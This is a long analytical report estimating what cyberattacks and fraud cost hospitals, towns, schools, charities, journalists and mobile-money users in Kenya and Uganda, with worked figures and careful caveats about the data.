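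The attack could still have been what forced the closures. Insurers set deadlines for bills, so a hospital that can't send them for months may lose some payments for good, and payments that arrive late can't cover wages due in the meantime. Judging how much this mattered would require knowing how much cash St Margaret's had before the attack, how much in payments it never collected, and how long similar hospitals survived. Without those figures, the most reasonable conclusion is that the attack weakened a hospital group that was already in trouble and may have brought the closures forward. For local residents, the closures affected emergency care much as a permanent ambulance diversion would.

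### What a loss total records

The 2020 attack on Universal Health Services, a large American hospital chain, cost the company $67 million. That is about twice the total losses the FBI counted from all ransomware complaints in 2025, because the FBI defines losses narrowly.

The FBI's total does not include deaths. The published estimates imply about 12 deaths a year among Medicare patients already in attacked hospitals. At the $13 million per death that the US Department of Transportation uses, these deaths would add about $150 million a year, nearly five times the FBI's total. Many of these patients were old and very ill, so some economists would use a lower value.

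Even a complete set of hospital accounts would leave out much of the harm. When an attack diverts an ambulance to a neighbouring hospital, the attacked hospital loses the payment and the neighbour receives it. Their combined financial loss is close to zero, even if the patient is harmed on the way.

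## What do attacks on local governments and schools cost residents?

Unlike a small firm, a town that loses money in an attack can't close. It still has to clear the roads and pay its share of school costs. Unless an insurer or another level of government pays, residents cover the loss through higher taxes, smaller reserves or worse services.

### Why local governments are exposed

A small city may run its water billing, building permits, payroll and libraries on one network, so a single intrusion can stop them all. Some schools have also put their building controls on their networks. In October 2026, attackers took control of the cameras, door locks and heating in one Idaho school district, according to Cybernews' *Ransomware chaos hits Richmond, Oneonta school districts as cyberattacks pile up*.

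Some local governments know about weaknesses and don't pay to fix them. In July 2024 the consulting firm Kroll told the city of Hoover, Alabama, that it lacked the safeguards to keep essential operations running during an attack. The city's head of IT had already asked for improvements, but the administration at the time did not fund them, according to Hoover Sun's *2nd Kroll report found significant vulnerabilities in Hoover IT system* (2026). This account comes mainly from the next mayor, who has a political reason to blame his predecessors. It is still believable, because voters notice cuts to services such as libraries sooner than they notice outdated IT equipment.

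Small places also have few security staff because, like small firms, they have few people to share the fixed costs.

Public records help thieves choose a payment to steal. Towns often publish their contracts and council minutes, so a thief may not need to read a supplier's email to learn about a payment, as the offender in the kitchen-fitting example did. After thieves stole $2.3 million from Peterborough, New Hampshire, in 2021, the town said they had used this openness to find its most valuable payments (CBS News' *Cybercriminals Steal $2.3 Million From Peterborough, NH*).

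Governing's *What Do Ransomware Attacks Truly Cost?* (2026) describes ransomware as more likely to hit state and local governments than almost any other major emergency. Attacks on any one place are still rare. The research firm Comparitech counted 41 ransomware attacks on American government bodies in the third quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier, according to ITPro's *‘No government entity, large or small, previously targeted or not, is immune’* (2026). At that rate, there would be 164 attacks a year. Even if all of them hit the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities and towns, about one in 240 would suffer a known attack each year. The count leaves out undisclosed attacks and email fraud.

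### A city and a town compared

In 2021, thieves posed by email as the local school district and a bridge contractor, and the town of Peterborough, New Hampshire, sent them three payments. New Hampshire Municipal Association's *Peterborough* (2022) lists $528,514 on 9 July, $1,233,559 on 23 July and $585,238 on 13 August. The Secret Service recovered $594,332, leaving a net loss of $1,752,979, or about $274 for each of the town's roughly 6,400 residents. The loss was 11% of the town's annual budget of a little over $15.8 million (NHPR, 2021), just above the 10% threshold for catastrophic loss.

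The thieves had first made contact in the spring, and nobody at the town hall noticed the misspellings in their emails (Concord Monitor). Five weeks passed between the first payment and the last, and the town could have kept the final $585,000 if it had discovered the fraud in that time.

Ransomware blocked much of Baltimore's network on 7 May 2019, and the city refused to pay the $76,000 ransom. Its budget office put the cost of the attack at $18.2 million or more, according to Conduit Street's *Baltimore City Estimates Cost of Ransomware Attack* (2019). That is about $31 for each of the city's roughly 590,000 residents, and about 0.6% of its yearly budget of roughly $3 billion. Peterborough's loss was nine times as large per resident and 18 times as large relative to its budget.

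The ransom demanded from Baltimore was less than half of one per cent of the final cost, but paying it would not have saved most of the money. The city would still have had to check and rebuild its systems, and criminals who take a ransom don't always restore the files.

Baltimore's total also includes about $8 million in lost or delayed revenue, according to ITPro's *Recovery costs for Baltimore hack to exceed $18m*. The city could not send water bills for more than three months, but residents still owed the money when billing resumed (The Washington Times, 2019). If Baltimore eventually collected the whole $8 million, the attack cost it about $10 million, or $17 per resident.

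Peterborough coped better than the 11% figure suggests. Its unrestricted reserves fell by only $111,179 over the year, to about $2.9 million, because it received unexpected revenue and saved money on a fibre project (Monadnock Ledger-Transcript). But the fall in reserves understates what residents lost, because without the theft the town could have used the extra money, except any insurance payment for the theft, to fund something else or cut taxes.

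In September 2026, thieves used fraudulent instructions to get Cranbury, New Jersey, a town of about 4,000 people, to wire them $26 million. The town had raised the money by selling bonds and meant to buy land with it as part of an affordable housing plan. The authorities seized $17.3 million, according to Hindustan Times' *The $26 Million Cyberheist Rocking a Small New Jersey Town*, which leaves about $8.7 million missing.

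The table compares these three cases with St Paul, Minnesota, where ransomware struck in 2025.

| Attack | Residents | Cost | Cost per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Paul, ransomware, 2025 | 310,000 | $2.5 million for the immediate response | $8 |
| Baltimore, ransomware, 2019 | 590,000 | $18.2 million, including delayed revenue | $31 |
| Peterborough, email fraud, 2021 | 6,400 | $1.75 million after recovery | $274 |
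| Cranbury, email fraud, 2026 | 4,000 | $8.7 million after recovery, before insurance | $2,200 |

Cranbury has a $5 million insurance policy, but its attorney does not know how much the insurer will pay. Even a full payment would leave $3.7 million of the $8.7 million loss uncovered, or about $925 per resident. If the town borrowed to spread the full loss over 20 years, each resident would pay about $109 a year before interest. A town is much safer than a household that loses its savings because it can spread a loss over many people and years.

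The four cases in the table show how badly one mistake can hurt a small town. A bridge costs much the same whether 6,000 or 600,000 people pay for it, so a single diverted payment can be a large share of a small town's budget. But four cases that mix ransomware with fraud can't show that small towns lose more per resident on average. Peterborough and Cranbury made the news because their losses were so large, and thousands of small towns lost nothing. If one small town in a thousand lost $274 per resident each year, the average across all of them would be 27 cents.

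### Costs outside the city budget

The Baltimore attack also blocked house sales. A buyer normally needs confirmation that the seller owes no property taxes or water charges, and the city's computers held those records. As a hypothetical example, suppose the attack delayed 1,000 sales and each delay cost a household $1,500 in rent, storage and mortgage fees. The total would be $1.5 million, or about $2.50 per resident, but the households that were moving would bear all of it, and it would not appear in the city's accounts.

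Delayed benefits can do more harm, because claimants usually have little saved. After an attack in October 2020, the London borough of Hackney struggled for months to process housing benefit claims. A tenant who waits two months for help with a £1,000 monthly rent can fall £2,000 behind. If the council later pays in full, its accounts show no loss, but by then the tenant may have borrowed at high interest or received an eviction notice.

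In St Paul, the disruption lasted for weeks. The city discovered the intrusion on 25 July 2025 and shut down its network three days later. It refused to pay a ransom, and on 11 August the attackers published some of the files they had stolen. They took about 43 gigabytes, including personal information on 12,484 people, according to the City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026).

Emergency calls worked throughout the disruption in St. Paul. Residents could pay water and rubbish bills online again by 10 September, and the city charged no late fees in the meantime (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Some online services return in St. Paul after cyberattack*, 2025). Public internet access at libraries and other city buildings returned on 18 September, nearly eight weeks after the attack (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *St. Paul public internet returns, marking milestone in cyberattack response*,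 2025). The city was still recovering in November (Route Fifty, *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout*, 2025).

The $2.5 million figure comes from Hoodline (2026), a local news site, and covers only the immediate response. The mayor's 2026 budget proposal included another $1 million to finish restoring and protecting the systems (MeriTalk). If the two sums don't overlap, they total about $11 per resident. The state also authorised $1.2 million in disaster aid (FOX 9, *St. Paul cyberattack*), so taxpayers elsewhere in Minnesota bore part of the cost. The National Guard helped too, and the city's figure probably excludes much of the cost of that work.

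### Lost schooling

State and local officials told GAO that pupils lost three days to three weeks of learning after an attack, and that recovery took two to nine months (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2022). Districts lost $50,000 to $1 million, partly from replacing computers and improving security (GAO).

These dollar figures leave out the lost lessons. American public schools spend roughly $17,000 per pupil a year, or about $94 for each of 180 school days. At that rate, three lost days are worth about $280 per pupil, and three lost weeks about $1,400. In a district with 3,000 pupils, three weeks would come to $4.2 million, several times the highest loss officials reported. This is an upper limit on the value of teaching that the district paid for and pupils did not receive, because it assumes that they learned nothing on those days and never made them up.

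Schools hit by ransomware may be able to keep teaching on paper. After an attack in October 2026, the school district in Richmond, Virginia, kept all 53 campuses open for its nearly 22,000 pupils, while three printing companies and the public library produced paper lessons. The smaller district of Oneonta, New York, closed for two days after a separate attack that week. A closure forces some parents to miss work or pay for childcare, which is harder for those without paid leave.

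The GAO's figures show what officials believed happened at a few schools, and the agency says nobody knows the national extent of the problem. A three-week disruption could mean three weeks of lost learning or almost none. To find out which, researchers would need to compare test scores with those in similar districts that had no attack.

Insurance often doesn't cover the full cost of recovery, and local taxpayers usually pay the rest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Districts brace for growing costs as cyber criminals target schools*.

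### Shared defence

Small local governments can reduce the fixed cost of security by sharing it. An analyst who identifies a new attack can warn 10,000 towns for little more than it costs to warn one. In the United States, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) sends warnings to state and local governments, runs sensors that detect intrusions and blocks connections to harmful websites. It is part of the non-profit Center for Internet Security, and federal subsidies let it offer free membership for more than 20 years.

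A bill from Senator Mark Warner would give the centre $50 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*. That is about 15 cents per American, and preventing three attacks a year as costly as Baltimore's would cover it. But no one has shown how many attacks the centre prevents. In its work on schools, the GAO found that federal agencies did not measure whether their own security services were effective.

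Shared defence should also help more against intrusion than against email fraud. Peterborough could have discovered that an email about a bridge was false by phoning the contractor, but not from a warning about new ransomware. The town has since introduced two-factor authentication for its finance staff and department heads.

### The end of federal funding

The federal government contributed $38 million to the centre in the 2022 fiscal year, according to StateTech (2022). In March 2025 it announced a $10 million cut, and the Center for Internet Security used its own money to keep services going. *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (Route Fifty, 2025) reports that all federal funding ended on 30 September 2025. The centre then began to depend on membership fees.

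MS-ISAC's membership fell from 18,574 organisations to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Washington State left because of a budget deficit, ending coverage for nearly 500 local bodies. Of the remaining members, 1,592 have annual budgets below $25 million, as a town like Peterborough would. Only 254 of them receive free or discounted membership.

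The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had funded the centre, presented the change as a move to direct support. CISA (2025) said the agreement had reached its planned end and that the new approach would strengthen accountability and make the most of the money. It offered local governments free vulnerability scans, regional advisers and access to grants. There is a reasonable case for making members pay, since a government that has to pay will ask whether a service is worth the price. Kentucky left after deciding that the service wasn't.

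Critics reply that local governments can't simply raise their prices to cover security, as the Washington Examiner opinion article *Washington limits states’ access to critical cyber resources* argues. They also doubt that CISA can fill the gap. Representative Delia Ramirez said at a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had roughly 1,100 vacant positions, according to MeriTalk's *State Tech Officials Urge Congress To Renew Cybersecurity Grants*.

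The critics' best argument is that one town's membership also protects others, because the centre can warn them when that town's sensor detects an attack. A town that considers only its own benefit will therefore pay for less protection than the country needs, and the poorest towns will be among the first to leave. The damage to the centre's data seems limited so far. Its chief executive says the quality of its threat information has not fallen, although he has an interest in saying so and the number of sensors has dropped slightly. The towns that left have lost more, since they no longer have the centre's full services.

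As part of the replacement, CISA offered grants from the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion over four years, 80% of it meant for local governments. Tennessee used its share to help protect nearly 90,000 computers and other devices on local networks. But recipients had to contribute more of their own money each year, and many local governments in North Dakota could not afford to (StateScoop).

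The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program expired in September 2025, the same month that CISA pointed to it as a source of help. Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, reports that a renewal bill passed the House but stalled in the Senate. MeriTalk, covering the May hearing, reports instead that Congress had renewed the programme without funding it. Either way, local governments were still waiting for new money. In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year.

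In August 2025 the government barred places with grant money left from spending it on the centre's membership or services. In June 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps run the grants, allowed them to buy individual services but not a membership that bundles several together (Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* (2026)). FEMA excluded membership because it could not match the fee to the cost of each service (StateScoop). Auditors normally have this concern, but a shared service is cheap partly because nobody prices each warning separately. The government appears to have relented since, because the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announces that grants can now pay for membership too.

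## What do intrusions cost charities, activists and journalists?

Most criminals who break into a charity's email want money and would just as readily steal it from a business. A government that breaks into a journalist's phone targets that journalist specifically, to learn who has been talking to them. Charities lose money and working time to ordinary crime, whereas spying mainly endangers people and seldom shows up in financial accounts.

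### Charities and ordinary crime

The British government's breaches survey also covers 1,085 registered charities. DSIT found that the charities noticed fewer breaches than businesses did and lost less from them, despite being less well protected.

| | Charities | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 28% | 43% |
| Had a bad outcome, among those that noticed one | 11% | 19% |
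| Median cost of a breach with a bad outcome | £150 | £560 |
| Cost exceeded by 10% of these breaches | £2,000 | £10,000 |
| Require two-factor authentication | 38% | 47% |
| Hold personal data without encryption or similar protection | 22% | 14% |
| Have some form of cyber insurance | 35% | 47% |

Richer charities were more likely to notice an attack, as were larger firms. Among charities with an income below £100,000 a year, 22% noticed one, compared with 57% of those with £500,000 or more.

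About 3% of all charities had a breach that did damage, compared with about 8% of businesses. The £150 median may be too low, because a charity records no cost when a volunteer spends a weekend resetting passwords. At the upper end, a loss of £2,000 would reach the 10% threshold for catastrophic loss at a village charity with an income of £20,000. Roughly 600 charities a year, or 3 in every 1,000, lose that much, but this estimate is based on only about six answers.

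Charities also worry about losing their donors' trust. One that relies on individual gifts told interviewers it was "paranoid" about protecting donors' data, because "if they don't trust us, we don't exist". Only 1% of the charities that noticed a breach or attack reported damage to their reputation, but most of those attacks were phishing emails that no donor heard about. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much a real leak would damage a charity's reputation.

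The CyberPeace Institute's *NGOs Serving Humanity at Risk* (2023), a study of 27 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in Geneva, describes three attacks in detail. At one NGO, an employee opened a PDF attached to a generic email, and the resulting ransomware destroyed more than a week of records. Another found that its website was sending visitors to a Chinese-language marketplace. The NGO had no backup, so the site was down for a month and took nine months to rebuild. Neither NGO thought the attackers had singled it out.

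The third NGO did think so. The offenders had copied one of its invoices, changed the bank details, and sent it to a foundation from an address with "nn" in place of "m". The foundation paid, and the bank refunded the payment a few months later. This was business email compromise, and the same trick would have worked on a commercial supplier.

The institute's chief executive, Stéphane Duguin, thought mass phishing and ransomware were a greater threat to NGOs than attacks aimed specifically at them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Non-Profits and NGOs Deal with Cyber-Attacks*.

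### Budgets tied to projects

Fifty-six percent of the Geneva NGOs had no budget for security, and a third had no IT support. The CyberPeace Institute explains that donors usually earmark their money for specific projects.

Suppose a charity with ten employees receives $600,000 a year, of which donors have reserved $540,000 for projects. The remaining $60,000 has to pay for rent, accounting and everything else. If security costs $12,000 a year, the illustrative figure used earlier for a ten-person firm, it would take 2% of the charity's income but 20% of the money it can spend freely. A 2% allowance in every grant would solve the problem, but the charity has to persuade a donor to pay for something that beneficiaries will never see.

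Earmarking is probably not the whole explanation. Of the Geneva NGOs with fewer than ten employees, 88% had no IT or security specialist, but very small businesses rarely have one either. Large organisations also complain about money. Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites, reports that fewer than a third of non-profits considered their security budgets adequate in 2025. That figure comes from NetHope's *2025 State of Humanitarian and Development Cybersecurity Report* (2025), which surveyed 30 of NetHope's global members, so it represents fewer than ten organisations. Security staff in many companies would probably also want larger budgets.

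Some charities now give the risk less attention. In Britain, the share of low-income charities whose leaders treat security as a high priority fell from 64% to 53% in a year, and the share that train their staff fell from 18% to 13%.

Companies and volunteers offer charities free protection. This helps, but the CyberPeace Institute, which runs one such programme, found that free tools often don't suit the way NGOs work and that somebody still has to operate them.

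### Journalists and activists as chosen targets

The best-known study of political intrusion is *Communities @ Risk* (2014), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The researchers followed ten civil society groups for four years (Citizen Lab, *Civil Society Organizations Face Onslaught of Persistent Computer Espionage Attacks*). The groups passed suspicious emails to the researchers, who examined the malicious software attached. The researchers also interviewed nine of the groups about how the attacks had affected them (*Civil Society Perspectives and Responses*).

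Citizen Lab concluded that human rights groups face the same threats as companies and governments but have far fewer resources for defence, according to VICE's *Why more human rights groups are getting hacked than ever*. Citizen Lab followed the same groups for years, which helped it find attacks that no one would have reported to the police. But the groups volunteered, and most worked on China or Tibet, so the study can't show how often a typical human rights group is attacked.

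Intruders now also target phones. In January 2025 WhatsApp said it had disrupted an attempt to infect about 90 users, including journalists and activists, with spyware from Paragon, an Israeli company that sells to governments. Such spyware can read a phone's messages without the owner clicking on anything. Those WhatsApp warned included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of an Italian news site. An Italian parliamentary committee later confirmed that the intelligence services had lawfully used the spyware against two activists from a migrant rescue group. It found no evidence that they had used it against Cancellato, and it did not identify who had.

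Governments and other clients can also hire private hackers, which is cheaper and makes the client harder to identify. In April 2026 the digital rights organisation Access Now exposed a hack-for-hire phishing campaign against two prominent Egyptian journalists who had criticised their government.

Website traffic provides some further evidence that attackers choose political targets. Nearly 5% of requests to the exiled media sites that Cloudflare protects were malicious, almost four times the rate for journalism organisations in general. Automated programs that attack every site they find should not hit exiled media at a higher rate. But a few large attacks can produce such a difference. In December 2025 one attack sent 427 million requests to elTOQUE, a Cuban outlet run from exile, which was about a fifth of all malicious requests to exiled media that year. The outlet suspects the attacker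 wanted to block its page of unofficial exchange rates, which the Cuban government has called "economic terrorism".

### Sources, silence and abandoned work

A journalist whose phone has been infected may lose no more money than the price of a new phone. The journalist's sources may suffer most. If each of the 90 people in the WhatsApp case had 200 contacts (an invented number), the intruders could have read messages from up to 18,000 people, nearly all of whom they had never tried to hack. Some of those people could lose their jobs or go to prison if exposed. China Digital Times, a US-based site that publishes censored Chinese news, told Cloudflare that its editors could face harassment or arrest on trips to China if their names became known.

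Fear of being watched by intruders can also make people give up lawful activities, which is known as a chilling effect. A source may stop answering messages, or an editor may drop a story that would put a source at risk. Other work continues but takes longer. A reporter who no longer trusts phones may spend a day travelling to a conversation that would have taken an hour, and so finish fewer investigations.

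Nobody knows how much spyware silences activists and journalists. There is no record of the articles they decided not to write, and activists under a repressive government also fear arrest, which could silence them even if their phones were safe. Some people respond to an attack by speaking out more. Researchers could count what journalists publish before and after they receive a spyware warning, and compare the change with that among similar journalists who received none. But only 90 people were warned at once, and only some of them are journalists, so such a study could detect only a large change.

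### The Red Cross breach

In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross discovered that intruders had broken into servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people (ICRC (2022)). The data belonged to Restoring Family Links, a programme that searches for people separated from their relatives by war, disaster or migration. The data included the names, locations and contact details of missing people, their families and detainees, according to The Soufan Center's *Cyber Attack on ICRC Jeopardizes Vast Personal Data* (2022).

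None of these people had an account they could have protected better. Some were on file only because a relative was looking for them. If a breach exposes which prison a refugee's brother is in, she can't make that information useless, as a bank customer can by changing a stolen password. An armed group could use the same data to find a family that had fled from it.

The ICRC took the affected servers offline (British Red Cross' *Cyber Security Breach on ICRC*). Before the attack, the programme reunited an average of 12 missing people with their families every day, according to ASIS International's *Cyberattack Harvests Sensitive Data on People Helped by the Red Cross*. At that rate, a month-long halt would have delayed reunions for about 360 people. The true number may be much smaller, because staff could continue some searches by simpler means.

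It is unclear whether the exposure itself harmed anyone. In its first statement, the ICRC said it had no sign that anyone had leaked or shared the data, and it appealed to the intruders not to do so. But spies can use stolen data without publishing them, and a family sought by armed men will probably never learn how the men got its address. People who hear of such a breach may also decide not to register a missing relative, and lose their best chance of finding that person.

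The intruders got in through a publicly known software flaw that the Red Cross had not yet patched. Automated programs look for such flaws everywhere, but some of the intruders' code was written to run only on the Red Cross's own servers, which suggests that they wanted these data in particular.

### What the attack counts measure

Published counts of attacks on charities and activists differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The CyberPeace Institute identified 137,713 attacks on non-profits worldwide in four years, according to the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth's *How cybersecurity is protecting nonprofits from digital threats*. DSIT estimates that British charities alone experienced 525,000 cyber crimes in one year, nearly all of them phishing. Cloudflare counted 38.5 billion malicious requests to the civil society sites it protects in the year to January 2026.

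About 82% of the malicious requests Cloudflare counted were part of attempts to overload a website, which can knock it offline without anyone breaking in. Most of the rest were probes for security flaws, nearly all sent by bots. Media organisations received one of these probes every seven seconds on average, but a single bot can send thousands, so this rate doesn't show how many attackers there were. One American publishing non-profit received 162 million probes in two months, more than 2% of the year's total for all the sites.

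None of the three counts shows how likely a given charity or activist is to be harmed. That requires a base rate, the number of victims divided by the number of people or organisations at risk. Mierzwa, Paliszkiewicz and Skarzyńska (2026) analysed three years of incidents at non-profits, but a list of incidents can't provide this rate without the number of organisations that could have appeared on it.

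Companies that supply the figures may also gain from them. The CyberPeace Institute repeats a claim from Microsoft that non-profits are the sector second most targeted by "cybercriminals", because they received 31% of Microsoft's warnings about attacks by states. Those warnings aren't evidence about ordinary criminals, and they cover only attacks that Microsoft detected against its own customers. Microsoft sells security products and supports the institute, as Microsoft's *The CyberPeace Institute is helping NGOs defend themselves* acknowledges. That doesn't make the number false, but independent researchers would need to see the data behind it to check it.

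Surveys can estimate the share of organisations attacked, but their samples are often small or self-selected. In Geneva, the institute approached 44 NGOs, and 41% of the 27 that took part, or about 11, said they had been attacked within three years. In a survey of about 100 non-profits in Washington State, 79% reported an attack within three years, according to Citizen Portal. If British charities faced an independent 28% risk each year, 63% would have at least one attack in three years, a figure between the other two. Differences in what people call an attack could easily explain all the variation between these figures. DSIT's random sample of British charities is the best of the three for ordinary crime, but it can't measure spyware, which victims usually don't notice.

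### What a helpline can show

Access Now runs a helpline that gives activists, journalists and bloggers free technical help at any hour, in nine languages, and aims to reply within two hours (The Manila Times (2021)). The helpline took about eight years to handle its first 10,000 cases, or roughly 1,250 a year. Access Now says it helped more than 3,000 members of civil society in 2023.

Demand for help has probably grown, although one figure counts cases and the other counts people. It's less clear that intrusion has grown as much. More people may have heard of the helpline, and Access Now also advises people who have received a spyware warning from Apple. A new batch of warnings could bring in hundreds of requests even if spyware had become no more common. The helpline's figures also leave out people who never hear of it or are too frightened to contact it.

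Helplines also handle many problems other than intrusions. The Manila Times columnist wished she had known about Access Now in 2014, when Facebook blocked her news site for over a year. In Pakistan, another helpline received 3,012 new complaints in 2025, 2,586 (86%) of them about online harassment (Digital Rights Foundation's *Rise in cases involving minors flags urgent child online safety crisis* (2026)). Its records are useful for deciding how many advisers to hire and what to train them in, but not for estimating how many activists have spyware on their phones.

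### What cheaper intrusion would change

An intruder has a reason to attack when

p × V > c,

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the intruder, and c is the cost of trying. Suppose that one attempt in 200 on small charities succeeds and brings in $2,000. The average attempt then earns $10. If it takes an hour of work worth $20, a criminal will leave small charities alone. If software makes the attempt for ten cents, every small charity becomes worth attacking.

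Untargeted automated intrusion would therefore add mainly to the ordinary crime that charities already suffer. The smallest charities would be most at risk, because their low value to criminals would no longer protect them and they have the least money for defence.

Spying on activists and journalists works differently because the value of the information depends on who the intruder is. A list of a reporter's sources is worth almost nothing to a thief, but a government may consider it worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. With cheaper tools, a government that now watches only leading critics could also afford to watch local reporters and student organisers, though it would still need a reason to want their information.

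Ordinary criminals can expose vulnerable people even when they have no interest in them. If a ransomware gang steals a women's shelter's files, it may publish the residents' names to force the shelter to pay, and a violent former partner could then find them. More untargeted intrusion would make this kind of unintended harm more common. It would lead to more spying on journalists only if the intruders, or somebody who bought the stolen data, had a reason to care about the journalists' work.

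## How do fraud and intrusion fall on low- and middle-income countries?

In Uganda, a person who loses money to fraud typically loses about $22. That would be trivial in American complaint data, but it is 23% of a typical household's monthly income in the areas covered by the *Uganda 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025). The survey is part of a series by Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research non-profit, on people who use digital financial services, which in East Africa are mostly mobile money.

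### How mobile money fraud works

A mobile money account is an electronic wallet that uses a phone number as its account number. Customers don't need a bank account, and they pay with a PIN, often through text menus that work on the cheapest phones. Agents, many of them shopkeepers, convert cash to electronic money and back. In Kenya, more than 86% of adults use mobile money for everyday transactions, according to IDOS's *How to make mobile money and digital financial services work for consumers* (2025).

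The false reversal request is one of the most common scams in Kenya and Uganda. The victim gets a text message that looks like the phone company's notice of a $20 deposit. A minute later a stranger calls, says he sent his child's school fees to the wrong number, and begs for the money back. The victim sends $20 without checking the balance and loses their own money, because there was never a deposit.

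The trick works because people often do send money to the wrong number. In *Kenya 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2025), Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues found that 80% of people who used payment services had done so at some point, and 68% of those people could not get the money back. Across sub-Saharan Africa, about 25% of mobile money account owners have sent money to a wrong number, according to *Findex 2025 why financial inclusion needs to be more responsible* by CGAP, a financial inclusion partnership housed at the World Bank.

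In a SIM swap, the offender persuades the phone company's staff to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. The victim's phone loses its connection, and the offender receives the victim's calls and security codes, resets the PIN and empties the wallet. The *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), from the international police organisation INTERPOL, counts more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in Kenya in 2025 and puts the money taken from wallets at $3.8 million, or about $31 per card. It also reports that SIM-swap fraud rose by 327%, citing a news article whose headline refers to investigations at one phone company. Some of the rise may therefore come from that company investigating more.

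Other offenders pose as agents or phone company staff. They call the victim, claim there is a problem with the account, and either ask for the PIN or talk the victim through menu choices that end in a transfer.

Real agents sometimes cheat customers too, by charging more than the official fee. In Uganda, 8% of users had paid an extra fee in their last transaction with an agent, while in Kenya almost nobody had. At that rate, someone who visits a Ugandan agent every week would pay extra about four times a year. Only 4% of overcharged customers made a formal complaint, and only 18% knew how to. Innovations for Poverty Action's earlier *Uganda Consumer Protection in Digital Finance Survey* also found that overcharging was common and customers seldom reported it. Overcharging happens face to face, so it isn't strictly online fraud, but the same customers bear the cost.

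### What users report

For the 2025 surveys, interviewers approached people in markets and questioned those who had used digital finance in the past year.

| | Kenya | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Faced a fraud attempt in the past year | 70% | 61% |
| Lost money to fraud in the past year | 14% | 9% |
| Ever lost money to fraud | 36% | 22% |
| Median loss, most recent fraud | $19 | $22 |
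| Would find it hard to raise emergency money within 30 days | 81% (for $100) | 51% (for $52) |

These shares are probably too high for users in general. Half of the interviews took place in each country's two largest cities, while only 25% of Kenyan users and 19% of Ugandan users live in urban areas, and urban people were more likely to have lost money. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Kenya Consumer Protection in Digital Finance Survey Report* gives a much lower figure for Kenya. In its 2019 household survey, 8.4% of mobile money users had lost money, 70% of them through phone or text message fraud. That is about 6% of users, compared with 36% in 2025. Growth in fraud over those six years may explain part of the gap, but so may differences in the questions and samples.

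Fraud attempts seem to have become more common in Uganda, affecting 49% of users in 2021 and 61% in 2025, while Kenya's rate barely changed. However, interviewers phoned people in 2021 and met them in markets in 2025, so the Ugandan increase is uncertain. Figures are lower in Nigeria, where nearly one in four users reported unexpected fees or a fraud attempt, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *What Digital Financial Services Users Are Really Facing* (2025).

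A $22 loss can cause hardship even though it falls far below the flat 10% threshold for catastrophic loss, so a flat percentage is misleading here too. If the loss is 23% of a month's income, it is about 2% of a year's. But a household that lives on about $96 a month may have nothing left after food and rent, and any loss then counts as a source of hardship under WHO's newer test. Half of the Ugandan respondents would struggle to raise $52 in a month, so replacing $22 could mean skipping meals or taking out a loan. In the welfare formula with η = 1, losing 2% of a year's income does the same harm at any income, so the equivalent loss for an American household on $84,000 a year is about $1,600.

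Victims seldom get their money back. Of the Ugandans who had lost money to fraud or unexpected fees, or had trouble with the service, 27% complained. Among complainants who had lost money, 20% recovered some or all of it. In Kenya, the figures were 43% and 41%. Complaining can also cost money for phone credit or bus fare, and the Ugandans who paid such costs spent $4.32 on average. A 20% chance of recovering $22 is worth $4.40, so complaining was hardly worthwhile for them.

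### Do poorer countries lose more relative to their income?

The size of losses relative to income depends on whether they are compared with the country's income or the victim's. To estimate each country's loss, the researchers multiplied the average loss per interviewee, including people who lost nothing, by the number of users. In Kenya, $9.08 times 30.8 million users gives $280 million a year, or about 0.23% of GDP. In Uganda, $5.54 times 19.1 million users gives $106 million, or about 0.2%.

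As is usual in fraud surveys, a single false answer could greatly inflate either total. If one of the 1,000 Kenyans surveyed wrongly reported losing $3,000, that answer would account for about $92 million, a third of the national estimate.

Other estimates for Kenya are much higher. The survey company GeoPoll estimates that Kenyans lost 29.9 billion shillings to cyber-related fraud between July and September 2025, according to Radio Generation's *Kenyans lose Sh29.9 billion to cybercrime in three months, new report shows*. In its global survey for 2024, GASA, the anti-scam alliance, put losses at more than 3% of GDP in Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa. The table assumes a Kenyan GDP of $120 billion and an exchange rate of 130 shillings to the dollar.

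| Estimate for Kenya | Yearly loss | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| SIM swaps only (INTERPOL) | $3.8 million | 0.003% |
| Fraud against digital finance users (IPA's market interviews) | $280 million | 0.23% |
| Cyber-related fraud (GeoPoll, one quarter multiplied by four) | $920 million | 0.8% |
| All scams (GASA) | over $3.6 billion | over 3% |

GASA's figure is about 13 times IPA's. GASA covers more kinds of scam, but it also relies on online panels, whose members answer questionnaires, usually for small rewards. Almost any adult in Germany could join such a panel, but in Kenya members are likely to be richer than average and to spend more time online, so they have more to lose and meet more scammers. If researchers apply the panel's average loss to all adults, the national total will be too high. This bias grows as the share of people online falls, so it could make poor countries appear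 to lose more even if they don't.

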